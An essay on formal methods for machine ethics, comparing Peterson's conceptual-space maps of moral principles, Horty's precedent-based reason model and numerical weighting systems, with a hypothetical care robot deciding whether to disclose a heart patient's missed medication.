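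If each concept has one prototype and distance is measured in a straight line, every region is convex, meaning that any point on the line between two members is also a member. That sounds right for colours, since any shade between two reds is red, but in ethics it is a moral assumption. Suppose the care robot should keep quiet about a patient who is in almost no danger, and also about a dying patient whom no doctor could help. On a scale that records only danger, the heart patient lies between them, so a convex region would make the robot keep quiet about her too. A second dimension, for how much a doctor could do, would separate her from the other two, but a map with few dimensions may leave it out.

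Douven, Decock and colleagues (2011), in *Vagueness*, adopt Gärdenfors's approach as a working hypothesis and think it works very well for perceptual concepts. They caution that it doesn't obviously apply to abstract ones, and wonder what a prototypical instance of "tall", "poor" or "beautiful" would be. They also point out that distance in a conceptual space measures similarity in a particular respect, such as colour, not overall similarity. Both points matter for Peterson's project because fairness and autonomy are abstract, and he asks people only how similar two cases are "from a moral point of view".

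### Drawing the map

The mapmaker begins with short written descriptions of cases and asks people to rate how similar each pair is. Ten cases make 45 pairs. For his 2017 map, Peterson had 583 of his students at Texas A&M University rate pairs drawn from ten cases in the ethics of technology, with 30 to 52 students rating each pair. Lower ratings meant greater similarity, and the average ratings ranged from 0.9 for the most similar pair to 4.8 for the least similar. The standard deviation for each pair was a little over 1, which Peterson regards as fairly strong agreement.

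The next step is to turn the ratings into distances. If people rate similarity from 1 (very dissimilar) to 7 (very similar), the mapmaker can average the ratings for each pair and subtract the result from 8. A pair with an average similarity of 6 then gets a dissimilarity of 2.

A technique called multidimensional scaling then looks for an arrangement of points whose distances match these figures as closely as possible. Peterson compares the task to measuring the distances between ten remote towns with a tape laid along the ground, and then using the measurements to draw a flat map. The earth is round, so some distances will come out slightly wrong, and the aim is to keep the errors small. Ten moral cases may need as many as nine dimensions for all 45 distances to come out right, but Peterson uses two or three so that people can read the map. A common measure of the remaining error is

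stress = √( Σ [f(sᵢⱼ) − dᵢⱼ]² / Σ dᵢⱼ² )

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity rating for cases i and j, f is the conversion of ratings into distances that fits best, dᵢⱼ is the distance on the map, and both sums run over all the pairs. A stress of zero would mean a perfect fit.

Some dissimilarity ratings cannot be shown as distances on a map, because the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. Reviewers might find the heart patient very similar to the sleeping-tablet patient, because both are competent, and to the insulin patient, because both are in danger, but find the sleeping-tablet and insulin patients quite different from each other. If the three dissimilarities are 1, 1 and 6, the scaling program has to alter them to make a map.

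The mapmaker then has to find paradigm cases, by either the ex ante or the ex post method. The launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, after engineers had warned of possible leaks, is a good candidate for an ex ante paradigm, since 89.5 percent of the 583 students applied the precautionary principle to it. With the ex post method, the mapmaker takes all the cases to which most people applied a given principle and puts the paradigm at the average of their coordinates (their centre of gravity), even if no actual case lies there.

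Finally, the mapmaker draws the Voronoi regions around the paradigms. On Peterson's ex post map, nearly every case lay in the region of the principle that most students chose for it. The two exceptions were cases to which most students applied the precautionary principle, but which lay in the regions for sustainability and fairness. The match is encouraging, but the method guarantees some of it, because Peterson computes the centre of each region from the same choices that he then compares with the regions. It is more encouraging that he got nearly the same similarity ratings when he repeated the exercise with 240 philosophers.

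### Five principles for technology

The principles on Peterson's map are meant for judging technologies. The table states them and lists the cases that Verheyen and Peterson later used to represent them in *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?* (2020).

| Principle | Using a technology is right only if … | Representative cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit | its benefits exceed its costs by more than those of any alternative, counting everyone affected | Which car safety features to put first; whether to cut carbon emissions when that costs more than the damage it prevents |
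| Precautionary | people take reasonable measures against threats that are uncertain but not negligible | The *Challenger* launch; a ban on a solvent that causes cancer in animals |
| Sustainability | it does not seriously deplete natural, social or economic resources in the long term | A reservoir in Florida; biofuels for transport |
| Autonomy | it leaves the people affected as free and self-governing as before | Internet censorship in China; a Texas law that stopped cities from banning fracking |
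| Fairness | it does not cause unfair inequalities among the people affected | Subsidised broadband in North Dakota; a SpaceX launchpad near villagers who get no compensation |

The words "only if" mean that a principle can rule options out without choosing among the rest. If the heart patient's case falls under autonomy, the robot shouldn't tell her doctor against her wishes, but it may keep quiet or ask her again. If the case falls under precaution, the robot must take "reasonable" measures against a heart crisis, such as telling the doctor or perhaps pressing the patient to book a check-up. The map gives the robot a principle, but somebody still has to work out what the principle requires.

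### The heart patient on the map

To illustrate with invented coordinates, suppose a hospital has a two-dimensional map with two autonomy prototypes, at (1, 4) and (2, 5), and two precaution prototypes, at (4, 2) and (5, 1). Reviewers' ratings put the heart patient's case at (3, 3).

The distance from (3, 3) to each autonomy prototype is √5, or about 2.24. The distances to the precaution prototypes are √2, or about 1.41, and √8, or about 2.83. The robot could use these figures in at least three ways.

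| Rule | Autonomy | Precaution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the nearest single prototype | 2.24 | 1.41 | Precaution |
| Use the nearest group centre, (1.5, 4.5) or (4.5, 1.5) | 2.12 | 2.12 | Tie |
| Pair each autonomy prototype with each precaution prototype and count which is nearer | 2 of 4 pairings | 2 of 4 pairings | Half each |

Precaution wins both pairings that include (4, 2), and autonomy wins both that include (5, 1).

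The pairing rule comes from Douven and colleagues, who devised it to handle vague concepts. Some shades on the border between red and orange are plainly redder than others, but if each colour has a single prototype, every shade on the border is exactly as red as it is orange. So they let a concept have many prototypes, draw one Voronoi diagram for every way of choosing one prototype from each concept, and overlay the diagrams. Peterson reasons similarly about principles with two paradigms, and says a case can then fall in a moral grey area. Verheyen and Peterson suggest using the share of diagrams in which a principle covers a case as a rough measure of how far the principle applies. Five principles with two prototypes each give 2⁵ = 32 diagrams.

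The three rules use the same cases and ratings, without assigning utilities. Yet the first sends the robot towards the doctor, while the other two leave it undecided. The choice of rule therefore affects what happens to the patient, even though it looks like a technical detail that a hospital's ethics board might never see.

The choice of prototypes matters just as much. Suppose the hospital adds a third autonomy prototype at (2, 4), which is 1.41 from the heart patient's case. The first rule now gives a tie. The second gives autonomy, whose group centre is now 1.89 from the case. Under the third rule, autonomy wins three of the six pairings, precaution wins two, and one is a tie. The patient's situation hasn't changed. Someone who objected to the result of a utility function could ask to see the weights, but to object to this result, she would have to ask why the hospital added that case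 and how the program combines distances.

### Similar in what respect?

The best-known objection to the method concerns the similarity ratings. In a review of *The Ethics of Technology*, the book in which Peterson sets out the method, Shrader-Frechette follows the philosopher Nelson Goodman in holding that it makes no sense to ask how similar two things are without saying in what respect. One person may compare two cases by how catastrophic their consequences could be, and another by how fair they are. Their ratings of "moral similarity" then measure different things, and she sees little justification for averaging them.

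In his defence, Peterson doubts that people could make accurate comparisons along dimensions a researcher had fixed in advance. He would rather collect overall judgments and look for the dimensions afterwards. Shrader-Frechette replies that if people can't judge similarity in a named respect, there is no reason to trust their judgments of similarity in an unnamed one. This doesn't quite follow, since people can often tell that two faces look alike without being able to say which features are responsible. But other people can usually check a judgment about faces against a photograph, and no such check exists for moral similarity.

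The distance formula shows how much the respect in which cases are compared can matter. Suppose a case lies at (2, 2) on the hospital's map. For someone who weights both dimensions equally, its squared distance is 5 to the autonomy prototype at (1, 4) and 4 to the precaution prototype at (4, 2), so precaution governs it. For someone who gives the horizontal dimension twice the weight, the squared distances are 6 and 8, so autonomy governs it. These two people could disagree about which principle governs the case even if they agree on every fact about it and on every prototype.

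Lokhorst (2018), in the review *Martin Peterson*, repeats the objection and illustrates it with a list of traditional virtues, from acceptance to zeal, any of which might be the relevant respect in which cases are similar. He also finds Peterson's procedure unclear, because in one passage of the book people compute the paradigms from non-paradigmatic cases, and in another they start by identifying the paradigms. Peterson's distinction between ex post and ex ante paradigms probably explains the difference, but if so, the book describes two procedures that can produce different regions.

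Lokhorst also asks why there should be five principles, and why these five, when four or six would divide the map equally well. He asks why Peterson leaves out the maximin principle, which recommends the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and doesn't use a standard statistical technique to find out which principles matter. To Lokhorst, the five look like a list of fashionable topics in engineering ethics. Peterson claims that they are necessary and jointly sufficient for analysing ethical issues about technology, but he also treats the list as open to revision if people meet cases that the five can't plausibly handle. The second position is easier to defend, and a care robot would soon test it, because none of the five principles mentions confidentiality.

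Shrader-Frechette also argues that the case descriptions, at 100 to 200 words each, leave out so much that they predetermine the answer. Peterson's case about greenhouse gases quotes a passage on how much emissions have risen, and most respondents chose the sustainability principle. She points out that poor countries have emitted least and will suffer most, and that respondents might have chosen fairness if the description had included this. His case about closing Germany's nuclear plants after the Fukushima disaster mentions the meltdowns but not the legal limits on what the industry must pay after an accident, and most respondents chose precaution.

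A care robot would have the same difficulty every day. If its software summarises the heart patient as "competent adult, asks for privacy", her case will be closest to the autonomy prototypes, but if the summary is "cardiac patient, two missed doses", it will be closest to the precaution prototypes. Both summaries are true. The method takes the description as given, so whoever writes the program that produces it strongly influences the result.

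Someone or something also has to compare the cases, and the robot can't survey several hundred people while the patient waits for an answer. In a passage Shrader-Frechette quotes, Peterson suggests delegating the task to machines, which seems unavoidable for a robot. But a program trained to imitate people's ratings would pick up whatever mixture of respects they had in mind when comparing cases.

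### A test with engineering students

Verheyen and Peterson tried to answer these critics with data. They surveyed 475 students in a compulsory engineering ethics course at Texas A&M University and kept 392, after discarding 83 who failed an attention check, said they hadn't understood the instructions or admitted to a lack of effort. Each student rated the similarity of all 45 pairs of the ten cases in the table above, and chose for each case one of the five principles or "none of the principles listed here". One group of 173 chose principles first. The other 219 rated similarity first, before seeing the list of principles. The researchers told students to ignore accidental factual, physical or historical similarities, but didn't specify any respect in which to compare the cases.

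Verheyen and Peterson split each group of students in two, compared the average ratings of the halves, and found a reliability of .99, where 1 is perfect. But pairs of individual students agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of .29 in the first group and .23 in the second.

These results are compatible because averaging cancels out individual differences. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Verheyen and Peterson used, connects the two figures. If k people's ratings correlate at r on average, the reliability of their combined rating is

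R = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

For 173 students and a correlation of .29, the formula gives a reliability of .99. For half as many students it gives .97, the figure Verheyen and Peterson report for half the sample. They argue that reliability isn't just an effect of having many participants, because it stays so high in the smaller groups. But the formula predicts these values from weak agreement and a large number of students alone. The .99 shows that another few hundred students from the same course would produce nearly the same averages, but not that the students agreed with one another.

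It also does not rule out Shrader-Frechette's suspicion that no single idea of moral similarity lay behind the averages. If half the students had compared the cases by how catastrophic they were and the other half by how fair they were, a second sample with the same mixture would produce almost exactly the same averages.

The maps are better evidence against her. In three dimensions, the two cases for each principle lay close together, even though Verheyen and Peterson had chosen pairs with different subject matter, such as Chinese censorship and Texan fracking. The group that hadn't seen the principles produced much the same map as the group that had. The stress was .088 for both groups, just under the cut-off of .092, against an average of .140 for random data. The maps passed a second test more clearly, in which Verheyen and Peterson shuffled the ratings among the pairs of cases and checked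 how often a shuffled set fitted as well. In two dimensions, the autonomy and fairness cases were not clearly separated.

Verheyen and Peterson also fitted a model in which all the students share one map but each stretches or shrinks its dimensions. They found nobody whose ratings seemed unrelated to the shared map. If that is right, Shrader-Frechette goes too far when she says that people's answers "don't make logical contact", but she is right that people weight respects differently. Different weights alone can put a case under a different principle, as with the case at (2, 2).

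The students' choices of principle were similarly mixed. The intended principle was the most popular choice for every case, chosen by between 46 and 86 percent of students, but only 9 percent classified all ten cases as intended. That figure is less bad than it sounds, because if 70 percent of people made the intended choice on each case independently, only about 3 percent would do so on all ten. Still, most students would disagree with a robot that followed the group's map on at least one of the ten cases, which Verheyen and Peterson had picked for being typical.

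A more serious problem appeared when Verheyen and Peterson kept only one prototype per principle. Two cases for each of five principles give 32 such sets, and most of the resulting maps failed the shuffling test. Five cases supply only ten distances, so the test may have had little power. But they attribute the failures to the fact that the full map's structure comes mainly from the closeness of the two cases in each pair, and the map represents large distances less accurately than small ones. They reply, correctly, that theorists of conceptual spaces have good independent reasons to use several prototypes per concept. For a machine, though, the large distances are important because the boundary between autonomy and precaution runs midway between prototypes that are far apart, and a hard case like the heart patient's will tend to lie near it.

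The survey doesn't resolve the complaint about thin descriptions either. The new descriptions were as short as the old ones, and some repeated language from the principles. The fracking case ended with the question of whether it was right to restrict property owners' "independence, self-governance and freedom", which is nearly the wording of the autonomy principle. Students chose "none of the principles listed here" only 3 or 4 percent of the time, but this proves little because the cases had been written to fit the list. A stronger test would use long descriptions written by people who had never heard of the five principles, then check whether the map predicted respondents' judgments about cases that weren't used to draw it.

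Verheyen and Peterson argue that their data count against explaining people's judgments with a single principle, such as Mill's principle of utility. If people judged by one principle, they say, they would rate all the cases that satisfy it as fully similar to each other and maximally dissimilar to those that violate it, and the students' ratings weren't polarised in this way. But a utilitarian might well give graded ratings too, judging cases more or less similar according to how much happiness is at stake or how uncertain the outcomes are.

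They are more cautious about what the map can do for ethics. They say it shows only the result of balancing principles and leaves out the process, which is a retreat from Peterson's hope in 2017 that geometry would make balancing rigorous. To derive a recommendation from the map, they add the premise that people's similarity judgments are reasonably accurate on average, a version of the evidential premise applied to similarity instead of verdicts. Without this premise, the map can still reveal inconsistencies that need explaining, such as when a hospital's staff rate two confidentiality cases as nearly identical but apply different principles to them.

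One technical result does favour the method over a cardinal utility function. Verheyen and Peterson got similar maps when they used only the order of the ratings. Reviewers may therefore need to say only which of two pairs of cases is more alike, whereas a cardinal utility function depends on the size of the gaps between its values.

Drawing a dependable map takes many people and many comparisons. When Verheyen and Peterson drew random samples of 20 students, between 30 and 50 percent of the maps failed at least one statistical test, depending on the survey and the number of dimensions. With 80 students, the failure rate fell to between 1 and 14 percent. A hospital ethics committee of a dozen people is therefore too small to draw a dependable map of its own. Ten cases make 45 pairs to compare, and a hundred make 4,950. *Cheaper Spaces*, a paper on building similarity spaces, describes a quicker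 technique in which people arrange items on a surface, placing similar items closer together. But a single arrangement on a flat surface has only two dimensions, and the engineering cases needed three to separate autonomy from fairness.

### Measuring how well a machine is aligned

Peterson has since turned to measuring value alignment. He and Gärdenfors published *How to measure value alignment in AI* in 2024, and his own article *Aligning Technology with Human Values: The Measurement Problem* followed in 2025. Texas A&M University's *The ethics of AI* (2025) describes his plan for a scorecard that would help people judge whether one AI system is better aligned with moral values than another. He thinks society needs such comparisons to make informed choices about which technologies to adopt. He also says we can't get AI to do what we want unless we define terms such as "bias", "fairness"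 and "safety" very clearly.

That demand for definitions is in some tension with conceptual spaces, which are attractive because prototypes can replace definitions. Peterson could answer that a region on a map is a clear definition, since it determines whether a case counts as a matter of fairness. But the region's boundary moves when somebody adds a prototype or changes the rule for combining distances, as happened with the heart patient. Two laboratories could therefore both follow the method correctly and give the same system different fairness scores.

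A simple alignment score is also hard to interpret. Suppose a tester asks an AI system to rate the 45 pairs of engineering cases and correlates its answers with the students' average. If two students' ratings correlate at r on average, a single student's ratings will correlate with the average of a large group at roughly √r, which here is about .5. A system that scored .8 would match the group average better than a typical student does. This might mean that the system is well aligned, or only that it reproduces an average view that hardly any student holds.

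The score would also not measure conduct. A system could rate the *Challenger* launch and the suspect solvent as very similar, and pick the precautionary principle for both, but still recommend the launch. Verheyen and Peterson asked their students which principle should apply to each case, not what anyone should do in it. A tester checking whether the care robot will keep the heart patient's secret has to look at what the robot does when she asks, and needs an independent standard for whether that was right.

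## Precedents and the ranking of reasons

Lawyers in common-law countries also compare cases, but they do it by arguing over particular facts rather than by placing the cases on a map. A lawyer who wants a court to follow a precedent points to facts it shares with the current case, and her opponent points to facts that differ. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law have been turning this practice into programs and formal models since the 1980s. Some of them now want to use one such model, the philosopher John Horty's reason model, to guide machines outside the law.

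The most influential early program was HYPO, which Edwina Rissland and her student Kevin Ashley built to argue about trade secrets under American law. It compared a new dispute with 33 stored cases along 13 dimensions (Bench-Capon, *HYPO's Legacy*). A dimension is an aspect of a dispute that can favour either side to varying degrees, such as the competitive advantage the defendant gained from the secret. HYPO ranked one precedent above another only if the first shared with the new dispute every dimension that the second shared, and at least one more. In a dispute over blind rivets, one precedent shared three dimensions and another shared two, but neither ranked higher, because the first lacked at least one of the second's two.

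HYPO then produced an argument in three steps. It cited the best precedent for one side, replied for the other side by pointing out differences and citing other precedents, and then answered for the first side. Bench-Capon thinks a statistical technique such as nearest neighbour would have suited the project badly, because lawyers don't reason that way and the technique would have needed hundreds or thousands of cases. A hospital ethics board that judges a few dozen cases a year would also be short of cases for such a technique.

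HYPO's successor, CATO, replaced dimensions with factors, which are facts that count for one side of a decision. Horty's model starts from factors.

### How a decision ranks reasons

In the reason model, every factor favours one of two sides, and a reason is a set of factors that all favour the same side. A decided case consists of the factors that were present, the outcome, and the reason the court gave, which must come from the factors present on the winning side. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, sets out how such a case ranks reasons. Let X⁻ be the factors present on the losing side and R the reason the court gave. If U is a reason for the losing side and V a reason for the winning side, then U ranks below V, written U < V, exactly when

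U ⊆ X⁻ and R ⊆ V

Every factor in U was present in the case, and V includes at least the factors that the court cited. The court's reason and any larger reason that contains it therefore outrank every combination of the opposing factors in the case.

A file of cases is inconsistent if it ranks some reason U below another reason V and also ranks V below U. If the file is consistent, a court may decide a new case for a particular reason only if adding the decision keeps the file consistent. If every permissible reason supports the same side, the court has to decide for that side.

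Suppose the care robot's file lists five factors. Danger to life and repetition (three or more missed doses in a row) favour telling the doctor. Competence, a request for secrecy, and harm from disclosure favour silence. The reviewers approved of the first nurse's silence because her patient was competent, and of the second nurse's disclosure because her patient was in danger. The hospital's ethics board then considers the heart patient, who has missed only two doses.

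| Case | Factors for telling | Factors for silence | Decision and reason | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping tablets | Repetition | Competence | Silence, because of competence | {repetition} < {competence} |
| Insulin | Danger, repetition | None | Tell, because of danger | Danger outranks no opposing factor |
| Heart patient | Danger | Competence, secrecy | Tell, because of danger | {competence}, {secrecy} and {competence, secrecy} < {danger} |

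The two nurses' cases left the board free to keep the heart patient's secret or disclose it. No earlier decision had ranked danger against competence, because the insulin patient was confused. The board chose to disclose the secret, and that choice now constrains the robot.

The next patient is competent and in danger, and has missed four doses in a row, but hasn't asked for secrecy. Her competence is the only reason for silence. If the robot kept quiet for that reason, the file would rank {danger} below {competence}, but the heart patient's case already ranks {danger} higher. So the robot has to tell the doctor. It can cite danger as its reason, but not repetition alone, because the sleeping-tablets case ranks repetition below competence.

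The case changes if the patient's violent former husband works at the surgery and would see the report, because disclosure could then harm her. The robot may still tell the doctor because of the danger, or it may keep quiet because of the harm. Keeping quiet would rank {danger, repetition} below {harm}. This contradicts no earlier ranking, because harm from disclosure was absent from the heart patient's case and the board never ranked danger above it. Lawyers call this distinguishing a precedent. Whichever way the robot's supervisors decide, their decision adds a new ranking to the file.

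Mullins illustrates distinguishing with an example about animals on an airline. In the precedent, the airline could refuse to carry a passenger's pet crocodile because it posed a safety or hygiene risk, even though it was in a cage or on a leash. A second passenger then brings a dog that poses a similar risk. A court can decide for her on the grounds that the dog is her assistance animal, but not on the grounds that it is on a leash, since the crocodile's owner lost despite that kind of restraint.

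### Why the stated reason matters

If the heart patient had missed three doses and the board had still cited only the danger, the reason model would require the robot to tell the doctor about any competent patient in danger, even one who had missed a single dose. A rival, the result model, does not depend on the stated reason. It requires the same outcome only when the new case is at least as strong for the winning side as the precedent, meaning that it has all the factors that favoured that side and no opposing factors that the precedent lacked. A patient who had missed one dose would lack the factor of repetition, so the result model would leave the robot free to tell the doctor or not.

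Each decision thus gives more guidance under the reason model, but that guidance depends on how the reasons are worded. Mullins points out that later courts often reinterpret a precedent by treating as essential to the outcome a fact that the earlier court never cited. An engineer could likewise claim that the board had really meant danger together with repetition. Mullins shows that if courts may always do this, the reason model collapses into the result model and the stated reasons no longer constrain anyone. He answers that reinterpretation is a limited way of overruling a precedent rather than distinguishing it, and proposes further restrictions. For a hospital, the natural restriction is that only the board may reword its reasons.

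The model also treats a factor as either present or absent, while danger comes in degrees. Somebody has to decide how high the risk of a heart crisis must be to count as danger to life, and the model then treats all risks above that line alike. Horty has tried to let facts vary by degree. In *Modifying the reason model* (2020), he reports that his first version also collapsed into the result model, and he had to modify it to keep the two distinct.

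### Building a machine's norms one decision at a time

Horty argues in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* that courts are best understood as building a shared ranking of reasons, rather than as making and modifying rules. Many courts build this ranking piece by piece, each responding to the circumstances before it. Ilaria Canavotto, a philosopher who works with Horty, has proposed that machines could acquire their norms in the same way. She presented the idea in a 2023 University of Maryland talk, *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, with a robot childminder as the application. *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023) names Eric Pacuit as another collaborator.

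Thölke's *Towards a generalized Reason Model* (2024) describes the system Canavotto and Horty envisage. In this system, a program gathers cases, either by observing people or by using machine learning to extract facts from documents. It puts each case into logical form, and a separate reasoner works out what the precedents require in a new situation. Besides the childminder example, Canavotto and Horty apply the idea to choosing between possible recipients of a donor organ.

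The proposal is meant to avoid two problems. Programmers who write norms by hand can't foresee every exception, and engineers who train a network on examples often can't tell which norms it has learned. Under the piecemeal approach, parents or nurses only have to decide each case as it arises and say why, and anyone can later read what they decided. When the childminder refuses a request, it can cite the decision that required the refusal.

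*The Importance of Intermediate Factors* (Canavotto and Horty, 2023) gives a household example with richer reasons. Emma folded her clothes but threw her toys on the floor, and she handed in her homework but was inattentive in class. Her mother, Jo, lets her have ice cream. Jo reasons that Emma tidied her room and so behaved well at home, and that this matters more than her misbehaviour at school. The next day Max, who made his bed but interrupted his teacher, asks his father, Jack, for ice cream.

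If the file records only the basic facts, Jack is free to refuse, because nobody has compared making a bed with interrupting a teacher. If it also records the steps in Jo's reasoning, Jack has to say yes, because Max also behaved at home and misbehaved at school. Canavotto and Horty conclude that the intermediate steps are part of what a precedent requires. Recording them lets a small file govern many more cases, but a careless intermediate judgment then affects more cases too.

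Other researchers are building on Horty's work. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) gives artificial agents default rules with priorities, so that a rule loses its force when its conclusion conflicts with that of a higher-ranked rule that also applies. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) uses the same logic to design agents that learn by trial and error. In a project funded by the Viennese research funder WWTF, Ciabattoni, Horty and Mateis aim to translate large bodies of norms, such as traffic codes, into a form that AI systems can use and explain.

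Thölke thinks the basic model is too simple for general use, partly because it has only two outcomes and can't distinguish a narrow win from a clear one. The care robot has three options, since it could also tell a relative. Its designers could split the choice into two questions, first whether to tell anyone and then whom to tell. But a patient who would let her daughter know but not her doctor might be better served if the robot decided about each person separately.

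### Order, conflict and early mistakes

The order in which cases arrive can determine what the precedents on file require. Suppose a hospital has no precedents about danger. It sends the heart patient's case to a cardiologist, who thinks danger matters more than competence and secrecy together. It sends the case of another patient, who is competent and in danger but hasn't asked for secrecy, to a patients' advocate, who thinks competence matters more than danger.

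With the same cases and the same opinions, what the robot does depends on who decides first. If the advocate does, she chooses silence, and her decision is filed as a precedent that ranks danger below competence. The cardiologist then can't cite the danger as a reason to tell the doctor without contradicting her, so the robot keeps both patients' secrets. If the cardiologist decides first, he chooses to tell, and the advocate has to follow him, so the robot reports both patients.

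One reply is that a shared ranking is valuable even if a different one would have worked as well. *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* justifies precedent partly by its contribution to social coordination, and patients do benefit from being able to predict what a robot will reveal. This reply works well when both outcomes are acceptable, but it is a weak justification to offer a patient whose confidential information the robot disclosed because a cardiologist happened to be on duty that Monday.

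Unlike a court, which takes disputes as they come, a hospital can collect cases before it switches the robot on, ask each reviewer what she would decide without any precedents, and have a program run through the cases in many orders. It can then send the full board any cases whose outcomes depend on the order. This doesn't remove the disagreement, but it keeps the order in which cases happen to arrive from settling it.

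Conflicting precedents are a separate difficulty. Thölke observes that parents from several families are very unlikely to agree on everything, and two hospitals that pooled their files would have the same problem. Horty's original definition does not help, because a file that is already inconsistent stays inconsistent whatever the next decision is. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) illustrates that, under the result model, two conflicting precedents can require opposite outcomes in a third case.

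In *Precedential constraint derived from inconsistent case bases*, Canavotto (2022) develops Horty's suggestion that a new decision need only avoid adding inconsistencies. Her example concerns people who have moved abroad and want to pay income tax in their new country. Mr. A had a permanent job there but lost because he had spent only a month in the country. Mrs. B had a permanent job and a local bank account, and she had also spent only a month there, but she won because of her job. These decisions rank the job and the short stay in opposite ways.

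Mr. C has a permanent job abroad, has spent only a month there, and owns a house in his home country. He has to lose, because Mr. A's case shows that a job doesn't outweigh a short stay, and the house weakens Mr. C's position further. Mrs. B's case doesn't help him, because she had no house at home. A decision for him would rank the short stay and the house together below the job, which would create a new conflict with Mr. A's case.

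Canavotto proves that under this rule some reason is always permissible, and that a file never requires opposite decisions in the same case. She also shows that a machine can check a proposed decision quickly by comparing it with the cases themselves instead of examining every pair of opposing reasons. With ten factors on each side, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, such pairs. A file of 500 cases, split evenly between the two sides, would require at most 250 + 2 × 250 = 750 comparisons.

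When an inconsistent file permits either outcome, she suggests preferring a decision that fewer precedents oppose and at least as many support. Such a count is hard to interpret in a hospital. If one ward submits forty similar cases and another submits two, the opinion of the first ward's staff prevails because they had more patients of that kind, whether or not they judged better.

The most serious worry is that the file entrenches early mistakes. If the board was wrong to reveal the heart patient's secret, the robot will repeat the mistake with every competent patient in danger, unless a new factor lets it distinguish the precedent. The mistake may also be hard to detect, because patients who learn that the robot reports them may stop confiding in it, and the board will then see fewer of the cases that might have changed its mind.

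A defender of the model can reply that such mistakes are easy to trace. Each entry in the ranking comes from a particular decision, so a critic can find that decision and ask the board to overrule it. Removing the heart patient's case would free the robot to weigh danger against competence again and leave the rest of the ranking intact. But this works only if the robot's own decisions don't become precedents. If the robot had filed its report on the next patient as a precedent, with danger as the reason, competence would still rank below danger even after the board withdrew the heart patient's case. The hospital should therefore record which decisions people made freely and which ones followed from the file.

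### Two systems that put numbers back

A ranking of reasons settles little about combinations that no one has judged. Suppose one case ranks competence below danger and another ranks a request for secrecy below danger. The reason model leaves open whether danger also outranks competence and a request together. Numerical weights would give the machine an answer. If danger has a weight of 3 and the other two factors have weights of 2 each, the reasons for silence outweigh danger by 4 to 3. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024) similarly object in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* that Horty's earlier logic of default rules has no natural way to model how weights add up.

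GenEth, by Anderson and Anderson, was an early system that learned from numerically scored cases. As Alcaraz and colleagues describe it, experts first name the ethically relevant features of a field, such as preventing harm to a patient and respecting her autonomy, and then say which action is right in each of a set of dilemmas. Each action has a score for each feature, usually on a scale from −2 to 2, that shows how far the action promotes or violates it.

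Suppose telling the doctor scores 1 for preventing harm and −1 for autonomy, while silence scores −1 and 2. If the experts choose silence, the case shows that a gain of three points in autonomy can justify a loss of two points in preventing harm. GenEth uses inductive logic programming, which searches for general logical rules that fit a set of examples, to look for roughly the most general principle that the cases support. That principle determines which of two actions is right in a new case with the same features.

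GenEth produces a principle that people can read and dispute. Under such a principle, silence might be right whenever it gains at least three points of autonomy and loses at most two points of harm prevention. Because the principle uses thresholds, GenEth can put numbers on duties without adding them up. Its weakness is that it needs experts who agree. Alcaraz and colleagues note that someone must remove inconsistencies from the cases before the technique can work, whereas Canavotto's version of the reason model can use inconsistent cases unchanged.

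The system that Alcaraz and colleagues built gives each reason a numerical weight. Facts that aren't reasons themselves can change that weight. An amplifier increases it, an attenuator reduces it and an undercutter cancels it. The system scores each option by adding the weights of the reasons for it and subtracting the weights of the reasons against it, then permits the option or options with the highest total.

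In their example, a person has promised her mother that she will eat a piece of cake, but her hungry niece is looking on. The promise and her own pleasure each have a weight of 2, so eating the cake scores 4. The niece's hunger (3) and pleasure (2) favour giving her the cake, but she has stolen a toy, which counts 3 against, so giving scores 2. Then the mother releases the person from the promise, which cancels that reason, and the niece turns out to regret the theft, which reduces the theft's weight from 3 to 1. Eating now scores 2 and giving scores 4, so the person should give her niece the cake.

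Alcaraz and colleagues learned the weights from cases using a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions by selection, mixing and random mutation. Each candidate was a complete set of weights between 0 and 5. The algorithm kept ten candidates at a time, favoured those that reproduced the most verdicts, and ran for 100 generations.

They tested it on artificial cases. A computer generated a large random structure of reasons and modifiers with hidden weights, and then 500 cases with five options each. The algorithm learned from 200 of these and had to predict the permissible options in the other 300. With 50 considerations in the structure it was right about 90 percent of the time, and with 100 it stayed well above 80 percent. They also compared four formulas for how amplifiers and attenuators change a weight. These are the percentages of correct predictions with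 50 considerations:

| Formula | Learned weights | Learned from cases with 40% random noise | Equal weights, no learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 90.3 | 90.6 | 62.0 |
| Multiplicative | 92.1 | 92.6 | 69.1 |
| First mixed formula | 94.7 | 94.7 | 72.6 |
| Second mixed formula | 94.6 | 94.2 | 72.5 |

In the noisy condition, each training case had a 40 percent chance of getting a random verdict. The algorithm did about as well as before, and Alcaraz and colleagues take this as a sign that it could cope with real data. But people's moral errors often don't cancel out the way random errors tend to. If most reviewers are too quick to override confused patients, the algorithm will learn that prejudice as a weight.

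The last column may matter more for a designer. When Alcaraz and colleagues gave every consideration the same weight and skipped the learning, the system still got 62 to 73 percent of the cases right. They say that good weights contribute only about 30 to 40 percentage points of accuracy, but from their own figures the contribution appears smaller, between 22 and 28 points. Most of the performance came from specifying which facts are reasons, which side each one favours and what modifies what. The algorithm didn't learn any of this, so in a hospital experts would have to supply it.

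The artificial cases also came from the same kind of model that the algorithm was trying to fit. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can recover weights if moral verdicts come from adding them up. Testing whether reviewers reach their verdicts this way would require real cases, and Alcaraz and colleagues say that their system is not yet ready for any.

### Is a weight a utility?

This system looks much like a utility maximiser, since it gives each option a total and picks the highest. But its weights don't have to measure how good an outcome is. A promise can have a weight of 2 even if keeping it makes nobody better off. Alcaraz and colleagues regard their framework as neutral between ethical theories, and note that an act utilitarian could use it by treating the consequences of an act as the only reasons and their severity as the weights. The weights would then effectively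 be utilities.

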